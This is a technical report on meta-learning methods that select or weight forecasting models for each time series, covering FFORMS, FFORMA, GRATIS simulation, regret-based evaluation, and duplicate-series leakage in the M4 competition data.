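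By default, the R package tsfeatures computes only four groups of features (data frequency, decomposition, entropy and autocorrelation), none of which requires fitting an exponential smoothing or GARCH model. Some routers that choose between pretrained models use as few as four features. A firm can measure what the slow-to-compute features contribute by retraining the meta-learner without them. It can do this without refitting any forecasting models, because their errors are already in the table. It can also recompute features only once a month, since one more week hardly changes the trend strength of a three-year history.

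### Features that nobody designs by hand

Choosing features takes expertise, and a poor choice can make a meta-learner less accurate than a simple average. According to Li and colleagues, the Python package tsfresh offers thousands of features, while catch22 keeps 22 chosen from more than 7,000. They also describe how Theodorou and co-authors reduced a large set for the M5 sales data. That procedure first drops features that hardly vary between series. It then scores the rest by how well they separate similar series with different outcomes, groups features whose correlation exceeds 0.8, and keeps the best of each group. This left 42 features, some of them hard to interpret. The firm has to compute thousands of features only once, for the reference set, and on Monday it needs only the selected ones.

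*Forecasting with time series imaging* (Li, Kang and Li, 2019) turns each series into a recurrence plot, a picture in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* shows how far apart the values at times *i* and *j* are, up to a cap. Seasonal series produce diagonal stripes one season apart. The paper computes features from the pictures either with SIFT, an older image-recognition algorithm that finds distinctive points, or with neural networks already trained on photographs. The SIFT method gives 4,200 numbers per series, and the neural networks give between 1,000 and 2,048.

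The models in the pool and the type of meta-learner matched FFORMA's, so differences in accuracy mostly reflect the features. On M4, the SIFT features reached an OWA of 0.848 and the networks 0.850 to 0.855, while FFORMA, with 42 features, scored 0.838. Using a hundred times as many features did not improve accuracy. On 1,311 tourism series, the M4-trained meta-learner scored a MASE between 2.00 and 2.04, against 2.08 for the best single model. The paper does not compare it with a plain average of the nine models, so averaging alone may explain that improvement.

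A third approach ignores the history and computes features from the forecasts. Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, measure how much each pair of models disagrees, as a share of all the disagreement in the pool. If $f_{ih}$ is model *i*'s forecast *h* steps ahead, the feature for models *i* and *j* is

$$d_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{h}(f_{ih}-f_{jh})^2}{\sum_{a<b}\sum_{h}(f_{ah}-f_{bh})^2}$$

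Suppose three models forecast 94, 97 and 170 for next month. The squared differences between pairs of forecasts are 9, 5,776 and 5,329, so the two pairs that include the third model account for 99.9% of the disagreement. These features show which model differs most from the others, but not whether its forecast is wrong. The meta-learner has to learn from the reference set how often that model is right when it disagrees with the others.

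The paper's pool has eight models and therefore 28 pairs. The features are computed separately for the upper and lower limits of each model's forecast interval, which makes 56 features. On M4, the paper's method had a MASE of 1.548, against 1.559 for FFORMA's 42 features with the same pool, and a test on the methods' ranks found no significant difference. The equal-weights mean scored 1.904, but it was easy to beat on some data, such as the weekly series, where it scored 6.38 and the meta-learners scored about 2.2.

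A test on 955 monthly sales series from a North American food manufacturer is closer to the firm's situation. Each series had at most 27 months of history for fitting, and the same 955 series served as the reference set. The forecast-based features scored 0.937, the mean 0.956 and the 42 historical features 0.960 (lower is better). With short histories and few series, the historical features did not improve on the mean, and features measuring disagreement between the forecasts improved accuracy by 2%.

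The drawback is that the firm must run every model in the pool before it can compute any features. In the earlier three-model example, this takes about 111 units for every series, even when historical features would have picked the model that needs the least compute and used only 6 units.

### Simulating a reference set

Simulation helps when the firm has few series, or when its series are too similar. A simple simulator fits exponential smoothing or ARIMA models to real series and generates new series from the fitted models. Training data made this way may favour the models that produced it, which are usually in the pool as well.

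GRATIS instead uses mixtures of autoregressive models. An autoregressive model computes the next value as a weighted sum of recent values plus random noise. A mixture has *K* such models and picks one at random at every step:

$$x_t=\phi_{k0}+\phi_{k1}x_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_{kp}x_{t-p}+\sigma_k\varepsilon_t\quad\text{with probability }\alpha_k$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is standard normal noise, $\sigma_k$ sets its size, and the probabilities $\alpha_k$ sum to one. For example, one component with probability 0.99 might produce sales around 100, and another with probability 0.01 might produce sales around 300. The series would have a spike about once in a hundred periods, which a single autoregressive model with normal noise would almost never generate.

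The series vary because each one gets its own random parameters. *K* is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Each component has a 90% chance of describing changes rather than levels, which makes the series wander. It also has a 40% chance of describing changes from the same season a year earlier.

Kang, Hyndman and Li trained a meta-learner only on simulated series, 10,000 for each of three frequencies, and tested it on M3. Its overall median MASE was 0.831 when it picked one model and 0.807 when it weighted all nine, against 0.855 for ARIMA, the best single model, and 0.872 for the simple average. The mixture models that generated the training series forecast badly themselves, even though the series were useful for training. Fitting one to each yearly M3 series gave a median MASE of 2.31, against 1.71 for the meta-learner's selections.

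Generating 1,000 monthly series of 200 observations took 26 seconds on a laptop, so 10,000 would take under five minutes. Fitting FFORMPP's ten monthly models to those 10,000 would take about 18 hours at the speeds above. Inácio and colleagues avoid the fitting by generating new rows of the table instead of new series. Their meta-learner predicts whether a given model will make an unusually large error. Such errors are rare, so it has few examples of them to learn from. The SMOTE algorithm creates more by interpolating between similar rows. For example, two large-error rows with trend strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 and entropies of 0.6 and 0.4 could yield a third with 0.7 and 0.5. These rows are less reliable than those obtained by fitting models, because nobody checks whether a real series with those features would also have caused a large error.

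### Does simulated data help?

Talagala and colleagues trained two kinds of meta-learner with and without simulated series. One was ordinary linear regression, fitted separately for each forecasting model. The other was the Bayesian surface regression used in FFORMPP, a more flexible method that predicts all the models' errors together. The table shows MASE on M4. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average of the other three, weighted by the number of M4 series at each frequency.

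| Meta-learner | Reference set | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Published overall | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | M1 and M3 | 3.38 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Linear regression | plus simulated | 3.38 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Surface regression | M1 and M3 | 3.44 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Surface regression | plus simulated | 3.07 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 1.48 |

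The paper also gives FFORMPP an overall MASE of 1.57, which includes the weekly, daily and hourly series missing from both the 1.47 average and the two runs without simulation. The M4 winner's 1.53 covers all six frequencies, so comparing it with 1.47 would make FFORMPP look more accurate than the winner, which had a lower MASE at all six. The published overall scores for linear regression differ slightly from the values implied by their own columns.

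It is safer to compare results within each frequency. Simulated series lowered the error in five of the six cases and left it unchanged in the sixth, linear regression on yearly data. The largest gain was for surface regression on monthly series, where the error fell from 1.47 to 0.89. Without simulation, surface regression was clearly worse than linear regression on those series. Talagala and colleagues suggest that it may need many series to learn from, but the monthly set was the largest of the three, with 2,045 real series compared with 826 yearly ones.

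A difference in length may matter more. Inácio and colleagues counted an average of 117 observations per monthly series in M3 and 234 in M4. A meta-learner trained only on M1 and M3 would have had to extrapolate to much longer series, which flexible curves often do badly. Talagala and colleagues simulated monthly series with between 60 and 660 observations, a range they took from M4. They took nothing else from the test data, and this range may account for part of the gain.

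The flexible method did not win everywhere. On daily data, with simulated series alone for training, linear regression scored 3.32 and surface regression 3.62.

### Series outside the training range

A meta-learner's predictions are least reliable for series unlike any in its training data. Decision trees treat such a series like the nearest extreme case in that data, while a regression can predict forecast errors far outside the range in that data.

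Talagala and colleagues looked for M4 series unlike those in the reference set using principal component analysis, which replaces the many features with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. They plotted both sets of series on the first two sums, and most M4 series fell within the area covered by the reference set. The exceptions were some yearly series that were longer than any in the reference set, some quarterly series with stronger trends, and some monthly series with weaker seasonality. They propose adding simulated monthly series with seasonal strengths between 0.1 and 0.3. GRATIS can generate these because it can search for mixture parameters that produce the features a user specifies.

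Such a map can miss extreme values because the two sums captured only 51% of the variation in the yearly features and 48% in the monthly ones. A series can sit in the middle of the map and still be extreme in a feature that the map barely shows. A simpler check is to compare each feature of a new series with that feature's range in the reference set. If a feature falls outside its range, the firm can use the median of the pool instead of the meta-learner's choice.

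The GRATIS paper measures coverage by dividing a two-dimensional map of the features into 900 cells and counting the cells that contain series from one dataset but none from another. For monthly data, 3% of the cells held M4 series and no simulated ones, while 45% held M4 series and no M3 ones. The 45% is partly due to M3's size, since M3 has only 1,428 monthly series and the simulated set has 40,000.

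### Near-copies in M4

M4 has a different problem in its daily data, where many series are copies of parts of other series. A University of Tartu class discovered this while competing and described it in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020). Their program compared the last 14 days of each series with every 14-day stretch in all 4,227 daily series. If it found a correlation of at least 0.9999, it rescaled the 14 days after the match and used them as the forecast.

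The method, which copies values from matching series, could be used on 518 series. Its OWA on those was 0.092, so its errors were about a tenth of the benchmark's. On the full daily set, a median of five statistical models scored 0.995, and using copied values wherever possible lowered this to 0.903. In 26% of the cases where the program used a match, the copied values came from later dates than the forecast. Excluding those cases raised the score only to 0.917, so most of the gain did not depend on later values. A later search found 1,004 pairs that matched over long stretches, some of about 4,000 days. Ingel and colleagues suspect that the source databases contain duplicated segments, segments in the wrong order and wrong start dates.

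Copies can also mislead anyone who trains a meta-learner on M4 and tests it there. If the fortnight held out from one series matches the test fortnight of another, the training table records which model forecast that test fortnight best. The meta-learner never receives the values, so this leak is weaker than the one the students used, but it can still make results look better than they would on new data. Talagala and colleagues, who trained on other series, found that the daily M4 series cluster in one part of the feature map, which they attribute partly to the copies. A good daily score on M4 is therefore weak evidence that a method works well on varied daily data.

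The same program found matches for a smaller share of series at the other frequencies, with 6.0% of hourly, 2.8% of monthly and 0.8% of yearly series affected. Older data also contain copies. The R package *tsdataleaks* (2024), which searches for them automatically, flagged seven cases among the yearly M1 series, which are part of FFORMPP's reference set. Three would have helped a forecaster, two because the segments were identical and one because its segments differed only in scale and level.

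A firm's own catalogue may well contain duplicate series, for instance when a product gets a new code but keeps its old sales history. The forecaster can delete all but one copy of each series, or at least keep all the copies together when splitting the data into training and validation sets.

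## Picking one model for each series

The simplest way to use the training table is to label each row with only the name of the model that had the lowest error. FFORMS (Feature-based FORecast Model Selection) works this way. It first appeared as a 2018 working paper, and Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2023) published the final version as *Meta-learning how to forecast time series*. On Monday the firm computes a product's features and fits only the model FFORMS selects.

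### How FFORMS works

The forecaster adds simulated series to the real ones, using *seer*, the R package for FFORMS, which generates them from fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing models. The forecaster then builds the training table in the usual way, but labels each row with the model that had the lowest error and discards the errors themselves. A random forest learns to predict the label from the features.

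A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the rows with yes-or-no questions, such as whether trend strength exceeds 0.8, until most rows in a group share a label. To make the trees differ, the software trains each one on a random resample of the rows and bases each question on one of a few randomly chosen features. The forest in *seer*'s worked example has 100 trees, with 8 of the 25 features tried for each question. A new series gets the label that the most trees predict.

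The M4 series had 19 possible labels, though not every data frequency used all of them. Six are versions of exponential smoothing, with or without trend, damping and seasonality, and three belong to the ARIMA family. The others include white noise, the seasonal naive method, theta, a neural network, and the random walk with and without drift, which adds the average past change at each step. Several others suit data with two seasonal cycles, such as hourly data with daily and weekly patterns.

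FFORMS mostly uses features already described, such as length, trend strength and entropy. It adds statistics from tests of whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed level. Like FFORMA, it also uses smoothing parameters. These come from Holt's linear trend method, which the firm must first fit to every series.

The worked example trains the forest on the yearly series from the first M-Competition, without simulated ones, and then uses it to choose models for the 645 yearly M3 series. The forest picked the random walk with drift for 532 of them (82%) and ARIMA for 67. The firm would run ARIMA, the slow method, on about one series in ten. These selections are close to using the random walk with drift for every series.

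### How accurate it is

In the working paper, Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos tested FFORMS on the M1 and M3 series and found it about as accurate as several benchmarks and the usual automatic methods. Their later slides, *Peeking inside FFORMS* (2019), give its MASE on M4:

| Series | FFORMS | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic exponential smoothing | Random walk with drift | TBATS (several seasonal cycles) | Neural network | M4 winner |
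|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.17 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.07 | – | 4.06 | 2.98 |
| Quarterly | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| Monthly | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| Weekly | 2.31 | 2.55 | – | 2.68 | 2.49 | 4.04 | 2.36 |
| Daily | 3.57 | – | – | 3.25 | 3.27 | 3.90 | 3.45 |
| Hourly | 0.84 | – | – | 11.45 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95,000 of the 100,000, and at each of these frequencies at least one single model beat FFORMS, though not the same model each time. Weighting these three rows by their numbers of series gives 1.57 for FFORMS, 1.59 for automatic ARIMA, 1.61 for exponential smoothing and 1.68 for the random walk with drift, so FFORMS was slightly better than any one model used throughout. But using the random walk with drift for yearly data, exponential smoothing for quarterly data and ARIMA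 for monthly data would have scored 1.51. Those choices rely on hindsight, but a rule with three entries is easy to learn from older data, and the small forest trained on M1 already leaned towards the random walk with drift for yearly series.

FFORMS did best on weekly and hourly data, two small groups of 359 and 414 series, where it beat every individual model and the M4 winner. The hourly result makes sense because avoiding the wrong model greatly reduces the error there. The random walk with drift has a MASE of 11.45 on hourly data, compared with 1.09 for the neural network. On daily data, FFORMS lost to the random walk with drift.

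In the published version, the main argument for FFORMS is that it comes close to the most accurate methods and takes much less time to compute.

The slides also examine which features the forest relies on, partly by shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the forest performs. For yearly series, trend strength and a test statistic for wandering mattered most. Stability and lumpiness mattered least, which makes sense because the software sets both to zero for most short yearly series. For hourly series, the strength of the daily cycle mattered most.

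### What the label leaves out

Suppose three models have forecast errors of 1.31, 1.30 and 3.40 on a series. The second model has the lowest error, so it is the label. Training treats a tree's choice of the first model as just as wrong as a choice of the third, although the first model's error is only 0.01 above the lowest and the third's is 2.10 above it.

In an example from *seer*'s documentation, exponential smoothing scored 1.564 on the first yearly M3 series, automatic ARIMA 1.567 and the random walk 7.70. The first two models' forecasts six years ahead were 8,234 and 8,232. The label was exponential smoothing, so choosing either ARIMA or the random walk counted as wrong.

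Classification accuracy is the share of series for which a selector names the best model. Regret is the extra error from the model it chose. If $E_{ik}$ is the MASE of model *k* on series *i* and $S(i)$ is the chosen model, then

$$\text{regret}_i=E_{i,S(i)}-\min_k E_{ik}$$

The average regret equals the share of wrong choices multiplied by the average loss when the choice is wrong. Accuracy measures only how often the choice is wrong. In the *seer* example, the forest chose ARIMA for the first series and the random walk with drift for the second, where the neural network was best. Both choices were wrong, but the regret was 0.003 on the first series and 0.33 on the second.

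The next table shows two invented selectors on four series. The first three columns of numbers are the models' errors, and the last two give each selector's chosen model and its regret.

| Series | Model A | Model B | Model C | Selector 1 | Selector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 3.40 | B, 0 | A, 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.50 | B, 0 | A, 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.07 | C, 0 | A, 0.03 |
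| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.60 | C, 1.80 | A, 0 |

Selector 1 is right on three series out of four but has an average regret of 0.45, while Selector 2 is right on one and has an average regret of 0.015. If the firm compared them by how often they are right, it would choose Selector 1, whose forecasts are 42% less accurate on average. Selector 2 always picks model A, so it needs no meta-learner.

### Learning from the errors

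One alternative is to train a regression to predict each model's MASE from the features, then pick the model with the lowest prediction. Suppose that, among series with similar features, model A has a MASE of 1.00 on 60% of them and 3.00 on the other 40%, while model B always has a MASE of 1.10. A perfect classifier picks A because it wins more often, and gets an average MASE of 1.80. A perfect regression predicts 1.80 for A and 1.10 for B, so it picks B, even though B is the best model for only 40% of these series.

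Predicting each model's error also has two weaknesses. Much of the variation in MASE comes from series that are hard for every model, so the regression is fitted partly to variation that doesn't affect which model is best. Predicting how far each model's error lies from the pool's average on the same series would avoid this. The second weakness is harder to avoid. Because the predictions are noisy, the model with the lowest predicted error tends to be one whose error the regression has underestimated, just as the winner of a short holdout tends to be lucky. On M4, picking the single model with the lowest predicted error was less accurate than using automatic ARIMA for every series.

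Another alternative is cost-sensitive training, which keeps the classifier but makes expensive mistakes count for more. With two models this is simple. The regret of a wrong choice is the gap between the two errors, so total regret is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\left|E_{i1}-E_{i2}\right|$$

With two candidate models, an ordinary classifier minimises regret directly if each row is weighted by the gap between the two models' errors. A row with errors of 1.30 and 1.31 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with errors of 1.30 and 3.40 gets a weight of 2.10. With more than two models, the penalty has to depend on which wrong model the classifier picks.

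Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, compared the two kinds of training on M4. Their pool had four statistical methods and ES-RNN, the mixture of exponential smoothing and a neural network that won the competition. One selector was a random forest trained on labels, as in FFORMS. The other used gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the ones before it. It learned to give each model a weight that kept the weighted average error low, and then used only the model with the highest weight. The scores are OWA, where lower is better:

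| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN, the best single model | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 |
| Plain average of all five | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Selector trained on labels | 0.752 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Selector trained on errors | 0.745 | 0.826 | 0.810 |

Training on errors instead of labels lowered OWA by less than 1%, and even that gain may come from the learner. The label-trained selector was a random forest of 100 small trees, while the error-trained one used boosted trees tuned over 300 rounds. On quarterly series, the label-trained selector had the lower median OWA. Both selectors beat the best single model by 2% or more, which supports selection more strongly than the FFORMS results on M4 do. However, Cawood and van Zyl trained on the competition entries' test-period errors for nine tenths of the series and tested on the remaining tenth. In practice, a forecaster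 would have only errors from earlier periods.

### Accepting more than one right answer

A label can also name several good models instead of one. In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026) do this for the settings of an ARIMA model, such as how many past values and past errors it uses. For seasonal data they consider 400 combinations. Many of these are almost equally accurate on any given series, so which one ranks first is mostly chance. They ran all 400 on each monthly and quarterly M4 series and labelled the most accurate quarter, about 100 combinations, as good. When they varied that share, very small shares gave the worst results and about one half gave the best.

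For a new monthly series, the meta-learner shortlists 25 combinations that it predicts will do well and whose errors are not too similar. The software then runs quick trials to choose one for the forecast. It fits all 25 to the latest four years of data, drops the worse half by AICc, doubles the window and repeats until one is left.

MetaARIMA had a lower MASE than automatic ARIMA on seven of nine datasets from M1, M3 and a tourism competition. On monthly M3 data it scored 0.714 against 0.737 and processed about 3,400 observations per series, including those for the features, which is 66% fewer than automatic ARIMA's 9,900. These figures count data processed, not run time, and they exclude the offline phase, which needed about 29 million model fits for the monthly and quarterly data alone. A firm whose series resemble M4's can skip that phase by using the trained version that Cerqueira and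 his co-authors have published.

### Cash machines and ozone

In *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach*, Barak, Nasiri and Rostamzadeh (2019) used the NN5 forecasting competition's 111 series of daily withdrawals from British cash machines. Each series covers 791 days, and the task was to forecast the next 56. They ranked eleven methods and formed pools from the best four, the best six, and the best six plus the seasonal naive method. A fourth pool contained four basic versions of exponential smoothing. They trained six classifiers on 80% of the series to predict the best model from 24 features, and tested them on the other 22.

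The table gives MASE on those 22 series for two of the classifiers, random forest and XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting). The oracle is a hypothetical selector that picks the model with the lowest actual error on each series, so its MASE is the lowest that picking one model per series could achieve.

| Pool | Best single model | Random forest | XGBoost | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best four | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.855 |
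| Best six | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.903 | 0.850 |
| Best six plus seasonal naive | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.837 |
| Four basic models | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.879 |

With the first pool, the random forest closed nearly half the gap between the best single model and the oracle. The gap is only 4%, so this reduced error by 2%. With the basic pool, there was almost nothing to gain, because two of the four models don't account for the weekly cycle and score about 1.68, and the other two are nearly tied.

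Adding the seasonal naive method improved the oracle, because that method was the best choice for four of the 22 series, but it made the random forest worse. A real selector may choose the extra model for the wrong series, which the oracle never does, and the seasonal naive method's average MASE on the test series was 1.00.

The study also shows that a classifier's regret can change while its accuracy stays the same. With all 24 features, most of the classifiers picked one of the two strongest methods for about 80% of the series. After Barak and colleagues cut the features to 12, some classifiers were right just as often as before, but their choices moved from the strongest methods to weaker ones. Twenty-two series are too few to rank the classifiers. XGBoost's error rose from 0.876 to 0.903 when the pool grew from four models to six, an increase as large as any gain in the table.

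*Driver-Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (da Costa, Novais and colleagues, 2026) compared a meta-learner with an exhaustive search. The task was to forecast hourly ozone levels at monitoring stations in three European cities from the weather and other pollutants. The series ranged in length from less than a day to 20 days, with about 50 series in each of four length groups. The search tried every combination of model, input window and method for choosing input variables, kept the one with the lowest error on a validation stretch the same length as the forecast horizon, and refitted it to all the data. The meta-learner, a neural network, predicted the three settings from features, so only one combination had to run.

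Their training target avoids the main fault of a label by giving near-equal options near-equal targets. They subtract each combination's error from the highest error and rescale the results to sum to one. Errors of 1.31, 1.30 and 3.40 become targets of 0.499, 0.501 and 0.

The meta-learner had lower average errors than the search, especially on short series and short horizons. One hour ahead, the search was worse than the naive benchmark for series of up to two days, while the meta-learner beat the benchmark in all four length groups. The meta-learner's lead over the search narrowed at 24 hours. The search probably did badly one hour ahead because it validated each combination on a single observation, so its choice was mostly luck. The meta-learner usually chose the naive method at that horizon, so much of its advantage came from avoiding complicated models. Da Costa and colleagues say the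 meta-learner needs less computing than the search. That follows from the design, but they give no run times, so how much less is unknown.

### The case for one good default

Instead of selecting a model for each series, a firm could use one well-chosen model for all of them. In *Evidence for the selection of forecasting methods*, Meade (2000) tested whether summary statistics of a series could predict the relative accuracy of nine methods. He built the selection rule from simulated series with known properties and tested it on the M-Competition data and a set of telecommunications series. The statistics could identify a good method, or a good group of methods, but not necessarily the best one. This is a problem for selection because a well-chosen default is already a good method and needs no features or reference set.

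Shah's result three years earlier fits the same pattern, since individual selection beat the best aggregate choice but not always significantly. The FFORMS results on the large M4 groups fit it too. The oracle also exaggerates the possible gain from selection. In the earlier example of five equally good models with noisy scores, an oracle would average 0.88 on a single holdout, but no selector could expect to do better than 1.00.

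One reply from defenders of selection is that better features would help. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) tested a narrow version of this idea on pretrained forecasting models. It shortlisted three models for held-out datasets based on how each model had performed on data with one structural property, such as changing seasonality. This gave a modest improvement over an overall ranking, and the paper concludes that one property or one error measure is not enough for reliable selection. Cerqueira and his co-authors suggest replacing hand-made features with a pretrained model's internal representations, but they have not yet tried this. However, thousands of image-based features did not beat FFORMA's 42, so more information about a series' history may not improve selection.

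The second reply, that selectors need more varied training data, is better supported. The meta-learner trained only on GRATIS simulations beat ARIMA, the best default, on M3 even when it picked one model per series.

The third reply is that training random forests on labels is a weak way to learn. Cawood and van Zyl's selectors support this only slightly, since changing both the learner and the target gained less than 1%.

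Default models have been improving too. On yearly data, a self-tuning version of theta beat MetaARIMA on all three datasets, scoring 2.61 against 3.09 on M3. On monthly data, Chronos-2, a pretrained model that Cerqueira and colleagues used without retraining, scored 0.867, 0.693 and 1.166 on M1, M3 and tourism, against 0.871, 0.714 and 1.166 for MetaARIMA. Using Chronos-2 for every series would remove the need for a selector, but each forecast would require running a large neural network.

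The case for selection is therefore strongest when the best default is slow. At the speeds measured for FFORMPP, automatic ARIMA would take about 37 hours for 30,000 monthly series on one machine, but under four hours if a selector sent it only a tenth of them. On M4's monthly data, though, FFORMS had a MASE 5% higher than ARIMA's, and was also less accurate than automatic exponential smoothing, which would take just under ten hours for the 30,000 series. When a fairly fast default forecasts better, the firm would have to check that the selector saves enough time to justify its offline phase.

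## Weighting every model in the pool

FFORMS learns only which model was best and discards the errors of the others. FFORMA (Feature-based FORecast Model Averaging) learns from the errors of all the models, then runs every model in the pool and weights each one according to the series' features. *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which took second place in the M4 competition.

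### Nine models and one set of weights

Montero-Manso chose models that the R package *forecast* can fit automatically. Five take substantial computation to fit: ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a small neural network that uses recent values, TBATS, and a method that removes the seasonal pattern and forecasts the rest by autoregression. Theta is quicker, and the naive method, the seasonal naive method and the random walk with drift take almost no computation. For ARIMA, Montero-Manso turned off the software's default shortcuts so that it searches all the candidate lag structures.

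To build the training table, the team held out one forecast horizon at the end of each M4 series, or less if the series was short. In their R code, *ensemble classifier*, the remaining part must have at least two seasonal cycles plus one observation, and never fewer than seven observations. The shortest quarterly M4 series has 16 observations and a horizon of eight. Holding out all eight would leave eight observations, one below the minimum of nine, so the code holds out seven.

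Each entry in the table is a model's contribution to OWA on that series, its MASE and sMAPE each divided by the benchmark's average over the dataset. The meta-learner is XGBoost, and the 42 features are its inputs. For each series it outputs nine scores, one per model, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. A softmax turns them into weights. If $p_m$ is the score of model *m*, its weight is

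$$w_m=\frac{e^{p_m}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}$$

The weights are always positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 become weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. If those three models forecast 210, 200 and 240, the combined forecast is about 210. Each series has the same weights at every step of its horizon. Any negative forecast becomes zero at the end.

Montero-Manso tuned the trees by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try, and measured OWA by ten-fold cross-validation on the training table. The final settings were 94 rounds, a learning rate of 0.58 and trees up to 14 questions deep, each using 92% of the series and 77% of the features. Each round added one tree per model, making 846 trees in total. Other settings did slightly better in cross-validation, but he preferred these because they seemed less likely to overfit.

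### One training step

The loss for one series is the weighted average of the models' own errors:

$$\bar L=\sum_m w_m L_m$$

Training adds this up over all the series and looks for scores that make the total small. XGBoost needs to know how the loss changes when a score changes. Raising $p_m$ raises model *m*'s weight and lowers all the others, and the derivative of the softmax gives the amounts:

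$$\frac{\partial w_m}{\partial p_m}=w_m(1-w_m),\qquad \frac{\partial w_k}{\partial p_m}=-w_k w_m\quad (k\neq m)$$

Multiplying each by the matching error and adding up gives

$$G_m=\frac{\partial \bar L}{\partial p_m}=w_mL_m-w_m\sum_k w_kL_k=w_m\,(L_m-\bar L)$$

The gradient for a model's score is the model's weight times the difference between its error and the weighted average error. A model whose error is below that average has a negative gradient, so its score rises.

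If three models have errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 and equal weights, their weighted average error is 1.067. The gradients are (0.8 − 1.067)/3 = −0.089, (1.0 − 1.067)/3 = −0.022 and (1.4 − 1.067)/3 = 0.111. They sum to zero because any weight one model gains has to come from the others.

XGBoost also uses the second derivative, or Hessian, to decide how far to move. The exact one is $G_m(1-2w_m)$, which is negative here for the two better models, and a negative value would send the step the wrong way. The code replaces it with an upper bound that stays positive:

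$$H_m=w_m\big(L_m(1-w_m)-G_m\big)$$

In the example, this gives 0.207, 0.230 and 0.274. If a tree groups many series just like this one, each score changes by $-G_m/H_m$ times the learning rate of 0.58. The changes are +0.249, +0.056 and −0.235. The new weights are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25, and the weighted average error falls from 1.067 to 1.019.

### The lowest loss comes from a single model

If those rounds continued on the same series, the gap between the first model's score and the second's would grow by about 0.2 a round, and after 94 rounds the first model would have nearly all the weight. This happens because the loss is linear in the weights. A weighted average of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 reaches its minimum of 0.8 only when the first model has all the weight. For series with the same features, the exact minimum puts all the weight on the model with the lowest expected error. A perfectly trained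 FFORMA would therefore be a selector, equivalent to predicting each model's error by regression and picking the model with the lowest.

This fits Montero-Manso's interpretation of the weights as probabilities and of the loss as the average error of a forecaster who picks one model at random with those probabilities. FFORMA is trained to minimize that error, but it then averages the models' forecasts, using the probabilities as weights.

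The weights stay spread across models because training stops well short of the minimum loss. A softmax weight reaches 1 only when the score gap is infinite. XGBoost also adds 1 to the denominator of each step by default, which makes the steps much smaller when a group is small. If the group in the example held only that one series, the first model's score would rise by 0.04 instead of 0.25. The learning rate and the number of rounds matter just as much. The later R package defaults to a rate of 0.03 and 200 rounds, which in the toy example with a large group leaves the first model with about 92% of the weight instead of all of it. Much of FFORMA's averaging therefore comes from settings that limit the fit, and a firm that trains longer to reduce the loss will move towards selecting a single model.

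The loss also doesn't account for how the models' errors relate to one another. Suppose again that actual sales are 100. With equal weights, forecasts of 90 and 106 have the same loss as forecasts of 106 and 110, although the first pair's average misses by 2 and the second's by 8. Weights of 0.375 and 0.625 on the first pair would give exactly 100, but FFORMA's gradient would still move weight to the model that forecast 106. The gradient of the combined forecast's squared error, $2(f-y)\,w_m(f_m-f)$, is zero once the combined forecast *f* equals the actual value *y*.

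Near-copies cause a related problem. The seasonal naive and naive methods are identical on yearly data, which has no season, so their shared forecast starts training with two ninths of the weight, and the trees have to learn to reduce it.

For a convex measure such as MASE, the loss is an upper bound on the combined forecast's error. But FFORMA trains on OWA, and half of OWA is sMAPE, which isn't convex. If actual sales are 100 and two models forecast 100 and 300, their sMAPEs are 0% and 100%, which average 50%, but the mean forecast of 200 has an sMAPE of 67%. Such large misses are rare, so the bound probably holds on most series.

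The abstract of the published paper by Montero-Manso and colleagues says the goal is to minimise the loss "obtained from a weighted forecast combination", which sounds like the error of the combined forecast. But the competition documentation and the code use the weighted sum of the individual models' errors, as do Li and colleagues and *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022). The journal published a two-page erratum to the paper in 2021, which is worth reading alongside it when reimplementing the method.

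The simpler loss is practical because it needs only the table of errors, while a loss on the combined forecast needs every model's forecasts too. Montero-Manso also argues that probabilities overfit less than unrestricted weights. According to its documentation, the current R package, *FFORMA*, has one training objective for averaging and one for selection, and no longer reproduces the M4 results.

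### The M4 result

Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, list the competition scores next to those of their own method:

| M4 rank | Method | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ES-RNN, the winner | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| 2 | FFORMA | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| 3 | Third place | 1.547 | 0.841 |
| 18 | Theta, the best single model | 1.696 | 0.897 |
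| 39 | Simple average | 2.082 | 1.040 |

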